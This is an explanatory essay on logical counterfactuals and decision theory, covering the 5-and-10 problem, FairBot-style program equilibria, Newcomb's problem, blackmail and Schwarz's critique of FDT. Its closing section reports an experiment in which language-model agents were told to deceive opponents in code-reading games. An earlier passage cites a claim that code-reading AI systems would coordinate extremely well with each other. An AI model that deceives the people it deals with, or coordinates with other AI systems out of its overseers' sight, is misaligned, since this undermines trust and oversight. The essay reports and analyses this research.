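The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action to which the agent assigns probability zero. But according to Benson-Tilsen, in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this might raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

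Demski and Garrabrant argue that leaving the agent slightly unsure of its own action is also not enough. An agent that always turns left may think that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it expects turning right to go badly regardless of what is on the right. Making the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, works better, but the results can still mislead it about the effects of a policy. Suppose the agent wants a job as a security guard and the employer can read its code. A theft committed as a rare random experiment might go unpunished, even though a policy of stealing would keep the agent from getting the job.

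### Proof length as a test

Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate real counterfactuals from spurious ones: if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B would really happen if A were true. Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* showed that this fails. In the counterexample, an agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 would yield 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

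PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would pay 10. Yet PA proves that it would pay 0. Add to PA the assumption that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. In this enlarged system:

1. PA must be consistent, because otherwise the payoff would be 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded and PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10".
3. PA can check that this search succeeds, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
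4. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10. Being consistent, it cannot also prove that action 1 pays 0.
5. So adding the assumption to PA causes no contradiction.

The enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it must be inconsistent, so PA refutes the assumption and proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. PA cannot prove that action 1 yields 10, because it cannot rule out its own inconsistency, and if PA were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1 and get 0. By Garrabrant's test, the agent would really get 0 if it took action 1. The example also works if the agent's search is limited to length n. The length of the misleading proof then grows only in proportion to log n, while any proof that action 1 yields 10 is longer than n.

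Eisenstat traces the error to step 2, which reasons backwards from the action to the search that would have caused it. Pearl's do operation prevents this by cutting a variable off from its causes, but logic has no accepted equivalent. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new test that adds the consistency of PA as a premise before comparing proof lengths. This test gives the right answer here, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to it as well.

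### Replacing the agent

In Joshua Hickman's proposal of December 2021, one of several listed in the wiki entry *Spurious Counterfactuals*, the agent tries to prove what the environment would do with a substitute agent whose code simply takes the $5 in this situation, rather than what would happen if its own algorithm took the $5. Such a substitute is possible, so there is no contradiction from which to derive a spurious payoff.

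One reader replied that this is basically CDT, since putting in a substitute amounts to applying Pearl's do operation to the act. It might therefore fail on the problems that proof-based UDT was meant to solve. Hickman's own discussion of the Prisoner's Dilemma supports this. Suppose the opponent reads code and cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on its own. It would defect against a substitute that always cooperates, so the agent expects defection whatever it does, and defects.

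*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* objects more broadly to judging theories by the 5-and-10 problem. The bug is specific to agents that treat logical implications as counterfactuals, and almost any other design would avoid it. Avoiding it is therefore weak evidence that a theory handles counterfactuals correctly, and a proposal also needs a philosophical argument. That seems right, because Hickman's substitute easily avoids the bug but changes the decision theory.

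### Does FDT need counterpossibles?

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that FDT often does not need counterpossibles. The number of planets could have been seven, although the number eight could not have been seven. In the same way, "my decision algorithm" can mean whichever algorithm I use, and I could have used a different one. Supposing that my algorithm returned something else is then an ordinary supposition about me. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks this reading is arguably enough for the verdicts that FDT's supporters want.

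The supposition becomes impossible only if the agent is certain which function it runs and would stay certain whatever the output. Few people are in that position, though Kocurek allows that years of therapy or brain scans might put someone there. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might well be in that position. The proof-based agents above are of this kind, so Kocurek's first point does not solve the problem for them.

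Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved for those agents. Existing theories of counterpossibles add impossible worlds to the possible ones, or put mathematical facts into causal diagrams as if they could vary. Kocurek instead treats the supposition as a change in what the words mean. To suppose that a function returns a different output, the agent considers another interpretation of the terms, under which that sentence is true, and then asks what else is true under that interpretation.

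This also answers the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's worry that supposing a contradiction could give both a sentence and its negation a probability of 1. The agent's "not" may have changed meaning, while the theorist who calculates the probabilities keeps the ordinary one. However, Kocurek has no general rule for which reinterpretations are reasonable, and says that this depends on context. An FDT agent would need such a rule to know whether its twin's move changes along with its own. Logicians are still working on such theories, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

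Some recent work on learning agents uses probability instead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict their own actions together with what they will observe. Such an agent can treat its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do, which leads it to reason as EDT recommends. As long as it remains uncertain of its own action, it does not have to suppose anything impossible. Showing that such an agent behaves well is harder. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies versions of AIXI that model their own actions in the same way as their observations. It found few useful guarantees about which actions these versions would take, so it analysed the worst case, as if an adversary chose their actions.

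## Does cooperation between code readers support logical decision theory?

A program game involves two decisions: a player decides which program to submit, and that program, once running, has to output a move. Logical decision theory (LDT) is not needed to explain why a player would submit FairBot. LDT and causal decision theory (CDT) disagree about what a running program should do. The theorems about FairBot may still look like evidence for LDT, because two FairBots cooperate with each other, as do twins who follow LDT.

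### Choosing a program to submit

Suppose your opponent has already submitted FairBot and you follow CDT. FairBot will read whatever you submit, so your submission causally affects its move. If you submit DefectBot, FairBot finds no proof that you cooperate, so it defects and you get 1. If you submit FairBot, both programs cooperate, by Löb's theorem, and you get 2. You therefore have an ordinary causal reason to submit FairBot rather than DefectBot.

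The same is true of program equilibrium in general. It requires only that neither player could gain by submitting a different program, and a CDT player can check that. People who study code-reading programs also need not endorse cooperation. Ken Binmore considered games between such programs in the 1980s but, as Barasz and colleagues point out, rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

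The programs don't have to follow a decision theory either. In the 2026 interview, Filan remarked to Oesterheld that the first equilibrium programs do not compute expected utility. CliqueBot compares two texts and follows a fixed rule. FairBot's rule is more sophisticated, but it doesn't use the payoffs either, so it would make the same moves if they changed.

LDT is more closely connected to how researchers arrived at these programs. Barasz and colleagues were inspired by proposed alternatives to CDT and EDT. According to *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* on Arbital, an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to found, PrudentBot later turned out to be a special case of a general rule for choosing by proof. That rule is a form of LDT. So LDT can lead to programs that cooperate, but a player can have good reason to submit such a program without accepting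 LDT.

### An agent that already faces FairBot

Now suppose the agent is itself the submitted program. In an example from Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, the agent knows its opponent is FairBot, and FairBot has already read the agent's code and made its move. The agent's move can no longer affect FairBot.

A CDT agent treats FairBot's move as fixed, so it defects, as it does against a twin. But FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the agent cooperates. Because the agent defects, no such proof exists if Peano arithmetic is sound, so FairBot defects too and the agent gets a payoff of 1.

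An LDT agent asks what would follow from each output of its algorithm, including what FairBot would have been able to prove:

| Agent's move | Can FairBot prove that the agent cooperates? | FairBot's move | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | No | Defect | 1 |
| Cooperate | Yes | Cooperate | 2 |
| Cooperate | No | Defect | 0 |

The agent cooperates and gets 2 if FairBot can prove that the agent will cooperate. If the agent's reasoning is too complicated for FairBot to prove anything about it, cooperating earns 0 and the agent should defect. LDT therefore does not always recommend cooperating with FairBot.

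The example is harder if the agent learns FairBot's move before choosing its own. An EDT agent then defects as well, because its move is no longer evidence about FairBot's. An LDT agent that sees FairBot cooperate still cooperates, because FairBot would not have cooperated with an algorithm that defects at this point.

This resembles Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You must choose between taking only a closed box and taking both it and an open box containing $1,000. Before leaving, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both.

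A CDT agent takes both boxes, because the contents are already settled and the open box adds $1,000. An LDT agent takes only the closed box, because the prediction depends on the same algorithm as the choice. Agents who take one box get $990,000 on average, and those who take both get $11,000. FairBot's proof search corresponds to the prediction. Unlike the predictor, FairBot never wrongly predicts cooperation, though it may fail to predict cooperation that does occur.

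If a CDT agent could prepare for Newcomb's problem before the predictor made her prediction, it would want to commit to taking one box. In an example on Arbital, the agent pays $10 for a guard who will shoot it if it takes both. Once the predictor has left, the agent would pay another $10 to send the guard away. Supporters of LDT regard this reversal as a sign that CDT is incoherent. A defender of CDT can reply that hiring the guard influences the prediction, while dismissing the guard does not, so the agent has good reason to do both.

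Submitting FairBot is a commitment of the same kind. Its success shows what sort of program a player should want to have running. Supporting LDT also requires the premise that a rational agent should make the same choice as the program it would have wanted to submit. Defenders of CDT reject that premise, and no theorem about FairBot establishes it.

### Players who want different outcomes

Even for someone who accepts that step, the formal results cover few games. Slepnev had no method for players with unequal payoffs, and added in the discussion below *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that the existing solutions for agents with different algorithms worked only because they favoured one outcome in advance. FairBot, for example, looks for proofs of cooperation, which is a natural choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in other games the players may want to favour different outcomes. Barasz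 and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining problem, but do not solve that problem.

Arbital illustrates the bargaining problem with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which neither player knows when the last round will be. An LDT agent has a policy of cooperating in two rounds out of three, and defecting forever if its opponent ever defects. A CDT opponent who knows this can cooperate throughout and get 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 every three rounds, or refuse and get 3. It therefore cooperates, and the LDT agent gets 7 over the same three rounds.

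When both players are LDT agents, nobody has derived what they should do. Arbital applies Yudkowsky's informal suggestion to accept an unfair demand only some of the time, so that the other player doesn't gain by making it. Suppose you think that 6 each is fair and your opponent demands 7, which would leave you with 4. If you accept with probability 74% and otherwise always defect, your opponent expects 0.74 × 7 + 0.26 × 3 = 5.96, slightly less than the fair share. You expect only 3.74, so both players lose something when they honestly disagree about what is fair.

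Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". Their setting assumes that agents exchange source code with perfect reliability and then run computations that may be far too long to carry out. They take the results as evidence that a better approach to decision theory is possible, but not that it is practical. They also do not think the results apply directly to people, who can read each other's minds only very imperfectly, or to governments and companies.

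### Is there a best program?

No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. This is still true if the contest is restricted to programs like FairBot and PrudentBot, which act only on what they can prove about behaviour. Barasz and colleagues describe one such opponent, TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, and so rewards them for making a bad move in a different game.

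Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every situation. They claim that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, not to how it decides. A problem in which the predictor paid agents for following EDT would be unfair.

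By this standard, CliqueBot is an unfair opponent because it responds to a program's text, and TrollBot is unfair because it responds to a program's behaviour in a different game. FairBot comes closer to being fair, since it treats two programs alike whenever PA proves that they behave alike. But if two programs both cooperate with FairBot and it can prove this of only one, that program gets 2 and the other gets 0. The outcome then depends on how easy a program is to understand as well as on what it does.

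Fairness is also hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses, while agents who follow other theories may win. They think the fair comparison would give a CDT agent the corresponding game with a copy of itself, but they have no general method for constructing such comparisons. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld agreed that the outcome should depend on behaviour but doubted that this was enough.

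In real tournaments between code-reading programs, the results depend heavily on the other entrants. Oesterheld recalled one from around 2014 in which programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. As far as Oesterheld remembered, the winner contained such words but defected anyway. A program like that wins because of how its opponents are written, so its victory isn't evidence about which choices are rational.

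### Three uses of code reading

Supporters of LDT often use examples in which others can read an agent's code or predict its behaviour. One example, from Arbital, is an organisation run by a computer program whose code is public. Anyone who inspects the code can see that the program will never give in to blackmail. This refusal follows from the way the program evaluates every decision, rather than from a special rule about blackmail. The example assumes that blackmailers can work out what the code will do and that they make threats only when they expect payment.

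Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case. A blackmailer has information whose release would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent pays her $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. A CDT or EDT agent who receives the threat pays, because paying is now cheaper than exposure. An FDT agent refuses, because an agent whose algorithm refuses will rarely receive a threat.

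Refusing to pay is better only if the blackmailer predicts very accurately. An agent who would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000. If the blackmailer has a probability e of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average, which is less than $1,000 only if e is below 0.1%. The earlier examples of cooperation with an imperfect twin required far less accuracy.

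LDT also does not yet guarantee resistance to a cleverer blackmailer. In Arbital's "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma", each player has a third move that costs both players 100. Suppose your opponent predicts your policy and will use this move unless you cooperate unconditionally. LDT's current formula recommends unconditional cooperation, because every other policy leads to a loss of 100. Arbital describes this as the wrong answer. Deriving a general policy that refuses blackmail but still accepts mutually beneficial deals remains an open problem.

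In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an agent plays against its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. Cooperation is worthwhile for the agent only if the programmers also cooperate when they expect cooperation and defect when they expect defection, so the agent needs to know something about their policy. Arbital likewise advises cooperating with a good predictor if you can predict that it will cooperate only if it expects you to cooperate.

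The broadest claim is a prediction on Arbital that AI systems able to read each other's code, or guess it well, will be "extremely good at coordinating with each other". This assumes that having the code is enough to predict what it will do. That is true of FairBot, which follows one short rule, but a neural network's behaviour depends on a vast number of learned values, and the theorems about FairBot provide no way to prove what a network will do. The claim also assumes that the agents know enough about each other's knowledge. According to Arbital, two LDT agents might defect because one is unsure whether the other knows it is dealing with an LDT agent. Complete knowledge may not be necessary, since Duclaux and colleagues found in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments that programs could sustain more cooperation the more they knew about each other.

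### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the FDT paper for a journal and later explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018). In his version of the twin case, a prisoner called Twinky and her clone must each stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect), and neither cares about the other. Schwarz sides with CDT and thinks Twinky should confess. He considers this one of several situations in which irrational people do better.

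Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents outperform CDT agents, because this depends on how you measure performance. If you compare agents in the same situation, with the clone's move held fixed, the one who confesses always does better. If you compare whole populations of selfish agents, those who follow FDT often do better, partly because they face different situations. Schwarz thinks an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build could reasonably care about the population comparison, but that it is not the right test of a rational choice. The program game is much like the engineer's problem, so a CDT defender can accept all its results about which programs succeed.

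Even an engineer who wants cooperation does not have to build an FDT agent. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent that counts both players' payoffs equally values mutual cooperation at 4, defection by only one player at 3, and mutual defection at 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. However, such an agent would cooperate with DefectBot and get 0 itself, which FairBot avoids. Changing what Twinky cares about also does not settle what she should do if she is selfish.

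Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered the argument from dominance in their 2017 paper. To show that confessing is always better, one has to change Twinky's move while holding her clone's fixed, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer to the same sum. Each decision theory has its own way of imagining alternatives, and therefore its own notion of dominance, so they argue that dominance cannot settle which theory is right.

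They also reject the charge that an FDT agent is deluded about what it can control. A deterministic CDT agent also compares several acts, even though it can perform only one. In their view, imagining a different output from a decision function is no more mysterious than imagining a different act.

Schwarz does not accept the comparison. When he imagines Twinky acting differently, he also imagines her decision function returning a different output, so he is not supposing anything impossible about her. But he does not imagine any change in the clone. FDT's supporters need to explain why supposing that Twinky chooses differently should also mean supposing that the clone does, and they still lack a general theory of such suppositions. Schwarz admits that he cannot prove his verdict from premises that both sides accept.

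He also argues that dependence on a shared algorithm can lead to strange advice. Suppose that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than never have existed. You believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent would not have children and would be happier. The reasoning is the same as in the twin case, but here following it makes you miserable and can't benefit you, since you already exist.

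### Language models in open-source games

Language models can now write and read the programs in such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. For each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model had to say whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

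The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies, and 84.2% of the time when they replaced nearly all the meaningful names in the code. The models could therefore follow the logic of a program without relying on its labels. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Predicting play against a fixed cooperator is much easier than the problem FairBot solves, in which the opponent's move depends on a prediction of FairBot's move.

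The researchers then had pairs of agents, all based on the model Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both agents submitted Python programs, which could read each other's code before playing a ten-round game. Between stages, the agents could study the previous programs and results and write new programs. The researchers ran this ten times for each pairing, using both the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to their opponent.

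The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the non-deceptive and the deceptive types could form a stable population. In the Coin Game, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

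The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage. After that they relied more on the history of play, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, often resembling "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's previous move. In a repeated game, such a program can make cooperation worthwhile by punishing defection in the next round, without proving anything about its opponent or sharing an algorithm with it.

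Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner show that models can understand and write strategic code, but their experiments do not test whether models cooperate in a one-shot game or reason as LDT recommends. Every player used Kimi-K2, so the results do not show whether a model would treat a copy of itself differently from another model.
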